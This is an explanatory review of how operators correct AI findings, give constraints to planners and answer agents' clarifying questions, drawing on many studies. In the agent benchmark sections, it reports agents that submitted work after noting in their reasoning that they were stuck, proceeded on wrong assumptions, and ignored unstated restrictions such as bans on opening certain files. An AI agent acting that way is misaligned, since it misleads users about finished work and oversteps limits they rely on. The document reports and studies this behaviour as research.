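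Leakage is hard to detect because it does not reduce accuracy as long as nobody corrects the model's findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave an early warning when it found that the learned findings did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to pass only a yes or no to the second stage. This leaves less room for hidden information, but it also discards the difference between a finding the model is sure of and one it has barely detected. Another remedy is to train the two stages separately, with the second learning from true findings. In the X-ray experiments, this gave the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, but slightly higher error than the other methods when nobody corrected anything. A designer who expects few corrections might reasonably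 choose a different method.

### Correcting only some of the findings

Even without leakage, an accurate correction can also make a prediction worse. Suppose the patient in the arthritis example does have a narrowed joint space and calcification. Correcting all three findings gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. The original 69% was nearly right because the false bone spur made up for the two findings that the model had underestimated. By removing only the bone spur, the radiologist lowered the probability to 27%, much further from 73%.

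Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often correcting only some of a model's findings increases its error, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. The models also had a side channel, a route by which information outside the list could reach the second stage. Some had extra training to perform well once every attribute was correct, and on average they did. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss, a measure of error, rose above its starting level at some point. Harm was more common when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species.

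The researchers then added a training penalty for every correction that increased the loss. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and cut the largest increase in loss by 92.6%, with almost no change in accuracy.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, give good reason to doubt that this solved the problem. A model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score for avoiding harm, because no correction could make it worse. When they repeated the bird experiment, the penalty again reduced harm for all 80 lists. But it also made the predicted probabilities worse for all 80, mostly before any correction was made, and worse starting predictions make later harm look smaller. When they held the starting predictions fixed, the penalised model kept 8.5% of the harm from first corrections and only 9.3% of the benefit, which means the penalty had mainly made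 the model respond less to the expert.

They found a similar trade-off in breast ultrasound, using six descriptors that specialist readers had labelled. Training models against the worst possible set of corrections, rather than the average set, reduced harm, but in all 21 comparisons the loss of benefit was larger than the reduction in harm. The comparisons share data and models, so they are not independent. The models also predicted the descriptors poorly, so the result may not hold for better models. Still, anyone testing such a system should check its accuracy after corrections as well as how rarely corrections do harm.

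Another remedy is to let a correction to one finding update related findings. In the simple model above, removing the bone spur leaves the value for joint space at 0.6, even if the two findings usually occur together. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this assumption that findings are independent among the field's main limitations. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a module that revises related findings after each correction, which reduces the number of corrections needed. However, the module would presumably spread an expert's mistakes to related findings too.

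### Facts that are not on the list

Suppose the patient mentions that she fell off a ladder last week. If the model's list of findings doesn't include recent injuries, the radiologist has nowhere to enter the fall, however important it is. Engineers can add a finding for recent injuries, but they need past cases labelled with it to learn how much weight it should have.

A side channel does not help her either, because it lets the model use more of what is in the image, which doesn't show the ladder. It can also interfere with ordinary corrections because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the channel may still be responding to the bone spur she has just removed.

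Pugnana and colleagues had more success letting the model hand over the final decision, although a person who takes over that decision overrides the model instead of giving it information. In one of their image sets, the listed findings were not enough to distinguish a cat from a deer. When there was no penalty for asking a person, accuracy was 90.7% if the model could hand over only findings, 91.9% if it could hand over only the final decision, and 98.4% if it could do both.

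With a language model, the radiologist can type "the patient fell off a ladder last week" into the prompt. The model may be able to use this even if its designers never anticipated it, but she cannot be sure how it will affect the answer. In the three-finding model, changing bone spurs from 0.9 to 0 always lowers the score by 1.8, and anyone can check the sum. A sentence in a prompt has no fixed weight, so it might change the answer a lot or not at all, and a different wording might have a different effect.

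*NeRD* (2026) offers some evidence from skin diagnosis, using a model that writes out its findings in sentences before giving a diagnosis. In 73 cases where the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, the researchers replaced the false statements with true ones and prompted the model to diagnose again. Overall accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. A concept bottleneck model gained less and needed more corrections. However, the percentages fit a test set of 395 images, which would mean that only 20 of the 73 diagnoses became right and 53 stayed wrong even with the findings corrected. Because the test included only wrong diagnoses, it also could not show how often correcting a finding would turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one.

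*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested the effect of adding text outside medicine. Its software describes a picture in a caption, and a separate classifier identifies the subject from the caption alone. Adding one fact to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes that the classifier most often got wrong. For flowers, accuracy on these classes rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the researchers chose facts typical of the correct class, which required knowing the answer first. A clinician adding a fact about a ladder would usually not know the answer beforehand.

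Neither experiment had an expert type in something the designers had not foreseen, where a prompt should have its main advantage over a list. An interface could offer both a prompt and a list. A language model could match the typed sentence to a listed finding, if there is one, and ask the radiologist to confirm it, so that the correction has a known weight. For information that matches no listed finding, such as the ladder, it could run the case with and without the sentence and show her both answers.

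## Entering constraints and goals into a planner

Operators can give software facts, such as a radiologist's correction to a finding or a note that the patient fell off a ladder. They can also give it rules, priorities or preferences, such as a dispatcher's ban on sending lorries past a school before nine o'clock.

Most planning software gives each possible plan a score and looks for the lowest one. A general form of the score is

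score(*p*) = Σ *wᵢ* × costᵢ(*p*) + Σ *λⱼ* × violationⱼ(*p*)

where *p* is a plan, the costs are quantities such as time and fuel, and the weights *w* set how much each cost matters. The dispatcher can enter the school rule as a hard constraint, which removes every plan that breaks it before the scoring starts. She can enter it as a soft constraint, which keeps those plans but adds a penalty *λ* to their scores. If her concern is the balance between time and fuel, she can change a weight.

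The table shows an invented example with three routes. The score is the number of minutes plus twice the number of litres of fuel.

| Route | Minutes | Litres | Original score | Penalty of 10 for passing the school | Hard constraint | Hard constraint and fuel weight cut to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the school | 50 | 8 | 66 | 76 | Removed | Removed |
| Ring road | 56 | 12 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 68 |
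| Back roads | 64 | 7 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 71 |

The planner first chooses the route past the school, and a penalty of 10 doesn't change that because the next-best route is 12 points behind. A penalty above 12 or a hard constraint moves the lorry to the back roads. If the delivery is also urgent and the dispatcher halves the weight on fuel, the planner chooses the ring road.

Weights alone would be a poor way to express the school rule. The route past the school is faster than the ring road and uses less fuel, so no positive weights on time and fuel can make the software choose the ring road. The dispatcher could make it choose the back roads by raising the fuel weight above 14, seven times its original value, but the software would then use that weight to plan every other delivery too.

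Many rules have exceptions. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, give the example of 33,000 feet, an "eastbound only" altitude over the continental United States. Air traffic control may let a plane fly west at that height if nothing is coming the other way. Software that treated the rule as a hard constraint would never suggest flying west at that altitude.

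People may not know how firm a rule is until they see a plan that breaks it. *U-Define* (2026) reports a user study of a language-model planning interface that accepts both hard constraints and soft ones (preferences). Nine participants set the hard constraints first and then adjusted their preferences. Five turned a preference into a hard constraint after the plan failed to satisfy it. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) recommends tools that let people refine and reconcile their constraints as they plan. People who must enter every rule at the start will probably leave some out.

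### Flight plans and the computer's first proposal

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how the timing of a computer's proposal affects the person who has to judge it. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used an experimental tool to reroute flights around bad weather. The tool showed the weather on a map and calculated fuel and arrival times for any route. Each pilot used one of three versions:

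- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next.
- In the constraint version, he could also set the maximum turbulence, the maximum precipitation and the destination, and ask for the shortest route that satisfied them.
- In the automatic version, he had all of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the outset, assuming no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination.

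The computer's help was useful when its model was adequate. In one case, pilots had to pass north or south of a storm. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south into headwinds, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three of those four had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

In another case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, stricter limits produced a more dangerous plan because the software had no way to represent the chance that the weather forecast was wrong. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily merge. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it suggested a better route to the west.

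| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Nearly all the pilots who received an automatic proposal worked out an alternative, so they did not accept the proposal blindly. Several produced the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

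Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In an earlier case, pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in and choose each leg. They could then see how close one leg came to a storm, and many left more room. Most pilots who received a finished route from the computer looked at it on the national map and saw nothing wrong.

Smith and colleagues report that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this was four pilots versus one in groups of ten, which could easily be due to chance. The effects in the simpler cases have stronger statistical support. Sketching a route did not guarantee a good plan. One pilot drew the poor eastern route, and another flew around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

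*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) concluded from both groups' data that an early recommendation can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. They may then never think of the missing consideration they might otherwise have supplied, such as doubt about the forecast.

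Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could offer the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that it could withhold any route that passes too close to a developing storm. They did not test either idea, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Daily constraints for the Mars rovers

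NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in January 2004, needed a new plan every Martian day. Staff on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on the science and prepare the commands. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the software that helped staff build these plans in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. MAPGEN already held the permanent rules, such as a ban on moving the arm while the rover was driving. It could not hold the scientists' intentions for a particular day, for example to space several atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart.

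Staff entered these "daily constraints" in a separate tool called the Constraint Editor. Most of them set a minimum or maximum time between two events, and the software worked out the effect on everything else. Suppose three images must start between 10:00 and 15:00, in order and at least 30 minutes apart. The first can then start no later than 14:00, and the software stops the operator from dragging it any later. If she drags it to 13:30, the software moves the second to 14:00 or later and the third to 14:30 or later.

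MAPGEN had a "plan all" command that produced a complete plan with close to the largest possible number of observations. Staff rarely used it because the person responsible for the plan had to defend it at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans had no structure that was easy to explain. The plans also didn't reflect preferences that nobody had been able to encode, such as which observations would be least missed if cut. Staff preferred to add a few observations at a time and check the result. They could also give an activity an approximate time and have the software place it as close to that time as the constraints allowed.

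The Constraint Editor accepted only hard constraints. A scientist could require three images to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. She could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not say that noon was best. Staff could approximate a preference by repeatedly tightening and loosening the limits, but this took too long. Bresina and colleagues later extended the editor to accept preferences about times and were working on ways to optimise them.

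MAPGEN is strong evidence that people can supply missing constraints every day under time pressure, because a real mission depended on it. But the account comes from its developers, who did not compare MAPGEN with another way of planning, so it cannot show how much the added constraints improved the science.

### Changing the objective during a mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators benefit from changing a scheduler's weights during a mission. Thirty people, mostly students, each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. The operators could create search tasks and accept, reject or modify the proposed schedule, but could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

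The scheduler could take five goals into account: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group had a fixed objective. A second group used radio buttons to select one goal at a time, and a third used checkboxes to select any combination. A selected goal had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of zero unless selected. Each person did two 20-minute missions, one with fixed instructions and one in which the priorities changed every five minutes.

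The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. However, the adjustable objective helped with some narrower tasks. When the instructions put finding targets first, the radio-button group found more of them in the first five minutes than either other group. Both groups with adjustable objectives were better than the fixed-objective group at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence arrived.

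The radio-button group, who could choose only one goal at a time, changed the objective 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for the checkbox group. Three operators, all using radio buttons, destroyed a target while the rules forbade it. Clare and colleagues suspect that the extra switching made mistakes more likely but say that inexperience or poor training could also explain them. The checkbox group rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their missions went no better overall.

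In an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions in advance and could sometimes adjust five weights. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface without adjustable weights. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other priorities, such as their own tolerance for risk. A plan that sacrifices target value or time for such a priority scores worse on the two measures, even though adjustable weights are meant to let operators add priorities that were left out. An organisation that offers adjustable weights has to decide which priorities operators may change before it can judge whether they chose well.

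### Ranking constraints for a spacecraft

A more recent design separates constraints from goals. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a US Air Force research programme for spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft. A neural network proposes each manoeuvre command. A separate safety filter lets the command through if it satisfies the constraints and otherwise replaces it, usually with the closest command that does.

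The operator's constraints go into this filter. They cover things such as separation from other spacecraft, speed, fuel, and keeping sensitive instruments from pointing at the Sun. On a settings screen, the operator can drag the constraints into order of priority, switch each one on or off, and set values such as a minimum battery charge. Help cards explain in words and pictures what each value controls.

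As a simplified example, suppose the minimum separation is 100 metres and the filter limits the closing speed, in metres per second, to 1% of the distance left above that minimum. At 150 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so if the network commands 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.5. If the operator raises the minimum separation to 120 metres, the limit at 150 metres falls to 0.3.

The operator expresses a goal by entering a preference, such as saving time or fuel. The interface then shows several courses of action as predicted flight paths, each from a different controller trained in advance with its own priorities. She picks one or substitutes her own plan. The team had hoped to let operators reweight the goals during a mission, but the training method it studied for this was not mature enough to include. The team also planned a timeline that would show when the filter intervened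 and which constraint caused the intervention.

Hobbs and colleagues developed the interface in discussions with members of the US Space Force, and the published screens are mock-ups. They analysed the controllers and the safety filter but left studies with operators for later. Nobody has yet shown that operators can rank these constraints sensibly or predict the effect of changing a value.

### When no plan satisfies every constraint

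Each added constraint can only shrink the set of acceptable plans, and eventually none may be left. A message that no plan exists does not help an operator decide which constraint to drop. MAPGEN could list a set of conflicting constraints, which staff found useful while editing constraints. During planning, however, the list could run to hundreds of items, and only the developers used it. Many of the items were the software's own decisions about the order of activities. Bresina and colleagues worked on summaries about a tenth as long, which could still contain dozens of items.

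*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) suggests narrowing the search to the constraints the user added. The problem had a solution before the user added them, so the software can relax them until a plan exists again and then examine what the removed constraints had prevented.

The software can also describe the conflict in different ways. Suppose the dispatcher wants deliveries to a hospital, a bakery and a hotel before nine, and also wants to avoid the school. The bakery is across town, so the lorry can reach it in time only by missing both of the other deadlines. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) presents a tool that would list the smallest sets of goals that cannot be achieved together. Here, one set is the hospital and the bakery, and the other is the bakery and the hotel. *RADAR-X* (2020) proposes showing the largest sets that can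 be achieved. The dispatcher would then choose between keeping the hospital, the hotel and the school rule, or keeping the bakery and the school rule. The second list is easier to act on because each item is a possible decision, but either list can take a lot of computation, since twenty goals have more than a million subsets.

Other tools present the conflict differently. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes software that schedules as many tasks as it can and puts the rest in a row labelled "Unset", so the manager sees a nearly complete timetable as well as the conflict. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a user can ask a language model why the task is unsolvable. Its instructions are to explain the conflicts in ordinary words and leave the choice of goals to the user, because it has no information about how much she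 values each one.

### Forced plans, expired rules and side effects

An operator who already knows which plan she wants may adjust the weights until the software produces it. One participant in the experiment by Clare and colleagues wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The drone operator who sent false reports to steer the search had the same problem. A weight chosen this way does not reflect a real priority, and it keeps affecting later plans. Operators would not need the trick if they could ask for the plan directly. MAPGEN's staff could do so by giving an activity an approximate time, and the STARS interface would accept a manual plan.

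A constraint can also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. If a dispatcher bans a street on Monday because of roadworks and forgets to lift the ban, lorries may still be avoiding the street a month later. The software will not report a problem, because the plans are valid and only slightly worse. MAPGEN limited this risk because its daily constraints applied to particular activities in one day's plan. Its designers also planned a way to disable and re-enable constraints, but never built it. The STARS interface has this feature, though the operator still has to remember to use it. An expiry time and a short reason would be easy to add to each constraint, but none of these studies tested this.

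Side effects are harder to foresee because they can appear far from the setting that caused them. In the experiment with four vehicles, an operator who selected only area coverage caused the vehicles to neglect her own search tasks and the targets they had already found. MAPGEN limited such surprises by keeping each new plan as close as possible to the previous one, but staff still wanted to freeze part of a plan completely, which the software did not allow.

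Previews let the operator catch a side effect before accepting it. Clare and colleagues' interface showed the current schedule, the software's proposal and the operator's modified version side by side. When the operator dragged an unassigned task into the modified version, the software recalculated that schedule and updated the display, including the share of high-priority tasks that the vehicles would carry out. All three groups had this preview, so the experiment could not measure how much it helped. A preview has the same gaps as the model that produces it. The flight-planning tool showed pilots the fuel, arrival time and forecast turbulence for the eastern route, but none of those figures accounted for the chance that the two storms would merge.

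## Deciding when the system should ask

An operator who sees nothing wrong with a plan has no reason to mention the fact that would make it fail. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatcher who requests the day's delivery routes without mentioning that one driver must be back by 10:00. She may assume that the software already has the driver's hours. Unless the software asks, it may give that driver a route that ends after 10:00.

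Asking about everything does not work either. Burks and colleagues caution that designers must consider the operator's mental workload, since she may be constantly switching between tasks. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW* that a question interrupts the person and holds up the work until she replies, and that too many erode her trust in the software.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theory offers a way to choose. The value of information is the expected gain in the outcome from learning an answer before acting:

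value of information = expected outcome when acting after the answer − expected outcome when acting now

The system should ask a question if the value of the information it would gain is greater than the cost of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to software agents. The agent estimates the value of each question it could ask, subtracts the cost, and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking.

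Suppose a delivery robot reaches a flooded path. Proceeding is worth 10 if the path is safe and −100 if it is not, and waiting is worth 0. The robot estimates a 0.8 probability that the path is safe. Proceeding has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the robot should wait.

Suppose a robot scores 10 for taking a safe path, −100 for taking an unsafe one and 0 for waiting, and the path is safe in 80% of cases. A perfect answer from a person would let the robot proceed only in those cases, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A person who is right 90% of the time will correctly say "safe" in 72% of cases and wrongly say it in 2%, so her answer is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2. If she is right only 70% of the time, proceeding whenever she says "safe" would yield 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = −0.4. The robot should then wait whatever she says, so her answer is worth nothing.

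| Accuracy of the person | Chance of safety if she says "safe" | Chance of safety if she says "unsafe" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| 90% | 97% | 31% | 5.2 |
| 70% | 90.3% | 63% | 0 |

Proceeding is worthwhile only if the chance of safety is above 90.9%. The less accurate person's answer moves the robot's estimate from 80% to 90.3% if she says "safe" and to 63% if she says "unsafe". Both are below the threshold, so her answer is informative but never changes what the robot should do. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that a rule of asking whichever question reduces uncertainty most would miss this. The stakes also matter, since the same person's answer would be worth 2.6 if an accident meant a loss of 50 instead of 100.

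The calculation depends on the system's own estimate, so an overconfident system can fail to ask when it most needs to. If the robot wrongly put the chance of safety at 0.99, it would value proceeding at 8.9 and a perfect answer at 1. With a penalty of 2 for asking, it would drive into the water without asking.

### People who may be wrong or absent

Early planners assumed an ideal helper. In the oracular POMDP (OPOMDP), which Armstrong-Crews and Veloso introduced in 2007, a robot can always ask someone where it is, at a fixed cost, and the answer is always right. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaced this helper with ordinary people in their offices. Its model, the HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), gives each person an accuracy, a chance of answering and a cost of being asked. In the flooded-path example,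 a 90% accurate person who replies half the time is worth 2.6 if the robot waits when she doesn't reply.

The robot can learn these figures as it works. In a small simulation with two people who replied 70% and 40% of the time, it estimated 67% and 41%. It can update the wrong person's figure, though, because a lost robot does not know whose office it is outside. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that, unlike a noisy sensor, a person gives no new information when asked the same question again. They assume that an unanswered question places no burden on anyone, which seems optimistic, because someone may have stopped to read it.

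### Asking when several actions remain plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that needs no estimate of costs. For example, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option.

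KnowNo decides which options are still plausible using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases. The designers collect about 400 example situations, label the right action in each, and record the score the model gave it. Suppose they want the robot to succeed 90% of the time, and the right action scored at least 0.15 in about 90% of the examples. The robot then keeps every option that scores 0.15 or more. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.93 and nothing else reaches 0.15, it acts without asking.

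Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will then complete tasks at the chosen rate or better, even if the model's scores are poor. Poor scores leave more options on the list, so the robot asks more questions. The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples and that the person always answers correctly. It is also an average, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time overall might do much worse in rare situations. In their experiments, the method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives.

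KnowNo uses the same cut-off for asking for help whether a mistake would start a fire or only mean fetching the wrong mug. A value-of-information rule would distinguish these cases, but someone has to estimate numerically how bad a fire would be. The labelled examples that KnowNo needs to set its cut-off are probably easier to get than such estimates.

### Software agents with incomplete instructions

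KnowNo's robot chooses among a handful of next steps, but an agent based on a language model may take a hundred steps to repair a program or prepare a report, and any of them could require a detail the agent lacks. To test whether agents notice, researchers take tasks that agents can already do, remove some of the information, and provide a tool for asking the user, who is usually played by another language model that has the missing details.

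Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete tasks this way and ran agents on them to check which omissions mattered. On 100 tasks that involved using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 got at least one good result in three attempts on every task with full instructions, on 47% with incomplete instructions, and on 78% with incomplete instructions and the option to ask questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. An earlier benchmark of programming tasks, *Ambig-SWE* (2025), found that interaction improved performance by up to 74%, although models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones.

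Many gaps in the information a system needs are invisible until it starts work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) has 300 database and programming tasks, each with several gaps. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could read the tasks but not open the databases, and 61% when it could explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

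| Model | Database tasks: success with full information | Success when it must ask | Gaps found | Programming tasks: success with full information | Success when it must ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

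The success rates are lower than the detection rates partly because an agent fails unless it resolves every gap in a task. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four only 14% of the time. The agents also asked many irrelevant questions, and only between 26% and 57% of their questions concerned a real gap.

Noticing a gap and asking about it seem to be separate skills. The GPT models mostly went ahead on a wrong assumption. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

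Missing rules are especially easy to overlook because an agent can finish the job without them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions. They respected the restriction in 4.7% of the runs, and never completed the task and respected the restriction in the same run. The instructions contained no hint of a restriction, so an agent would have had to ask whether there was one.

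Agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, so the choice of harness can matter a lot. Because nobody answered the questions in this benchmark, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with that agent's result under full instructions. By that estimate, answers would raise success by 24 points when the instructions omitted the goal but by only 3 when they omitted a restriction.

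### Questions that would change the plan

A system should ask about a missing fact only if the answer could make a difference. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks in which an optimisation program can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. Their measure is related to the value of information but uses the worst case. It takes the safest plan an agent could make without knowing whether the fact is true, and calculates how far that plan could fall short.

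A fact can affect the result but not be worth asking about, because it leaves the best decision unchanged. In a task about blending sweets, the agent's records have out-of-date prices for two ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, while the true price of maltose does. Whether a fact matters also depends on what else the agent has learned. In a task about scheduling shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself but matters once the agent has the other hidden facts.

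Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with useless ones that sound the same. In the ride task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only vehicle 1's deadline affects the best plan. An agent that reasoned about its plan would ask about vehicle 1 first.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Final plans that could not be carried out |
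|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% |

When the models had every fact, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones, only a slight difference. That difference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still uncovered just 37% of the useful facts.

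Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost no questions. Proposing a wrong plan is an inefficient way to find out what is missing, and it is harder with real people than simulations suggest. When 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of a simulated operator's replies. The volunteers were told to answer only specific questions, which may have made them less forthcoming than a real dispatcher, but the simulated operator had the same rule. Benchmarks with simulated users may therefore make recovery from a mistake look easier than it is.

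### Asking early enough

If an agent spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, it has to start again. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much such delays hurt performance by giving agents the missing information at fixed points, whether or not they had asked for it. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of tool-use tasks.

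| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Data source or other input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Almost every step depends on the goal, so information about the goal lost value quickly. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information remains useful until about halfway through a task, but receiving it at 30% was only three points better than never receiving it. Some of these figures come from very few tasks, so the general decline is more reliable than any single number.

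When agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions. An interface could compensate by making the agent confirm the goal before it starts and look for data itself before asking about it.

### Improving the choice of questions

Training can help a model ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding relevant questions and the share of information gaps found, and penalising irrelevant or repeated questions. On new tasks, the model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so what it learned was apparently not specific to one field. The test used only 30 tasks from each field.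 *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes a related approach, basing the training on measurements of which missing information affects success in software tasks.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' software needs no training. It has a language model list what the user might want, simulate the user's answer to a possible question, and estimate how much that answer would improve the next action. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than a version that always asked. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks ranging from guessing an animal to diagnosing a disease. Both sets of results come from computer simulations or stored data, so they do not show how real users would respond.

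A system should sometimes act without asking and let the user object. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the software of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues often skipped the question, because a correction would supply the same information. That makes sense for an email the agent has drafted but not for one it has already sent. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions as the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort.

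### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks whose tasks deliberately leave out information suggest that agents ask too few questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examines real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

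Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and found that 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to request passwords or other access. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. This suggests that people volunteer information, but often only after they have seen the agent go wrong. More experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, perhaps because they had learned what to look for.

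These figures cannot show how many necessary questions the agent failed to ask. Claude itself classified the reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### The form of the question

A yes/no or multiple-choice question is quick to answer and easy for the software to evaluate in advance. Dong and colleagues allow only these forms because their method has to calculate what the agent would do after every possible answer. The right answer may be missing from the list, so KnowNo includes "an option not listed here" and lets the person supply the action.

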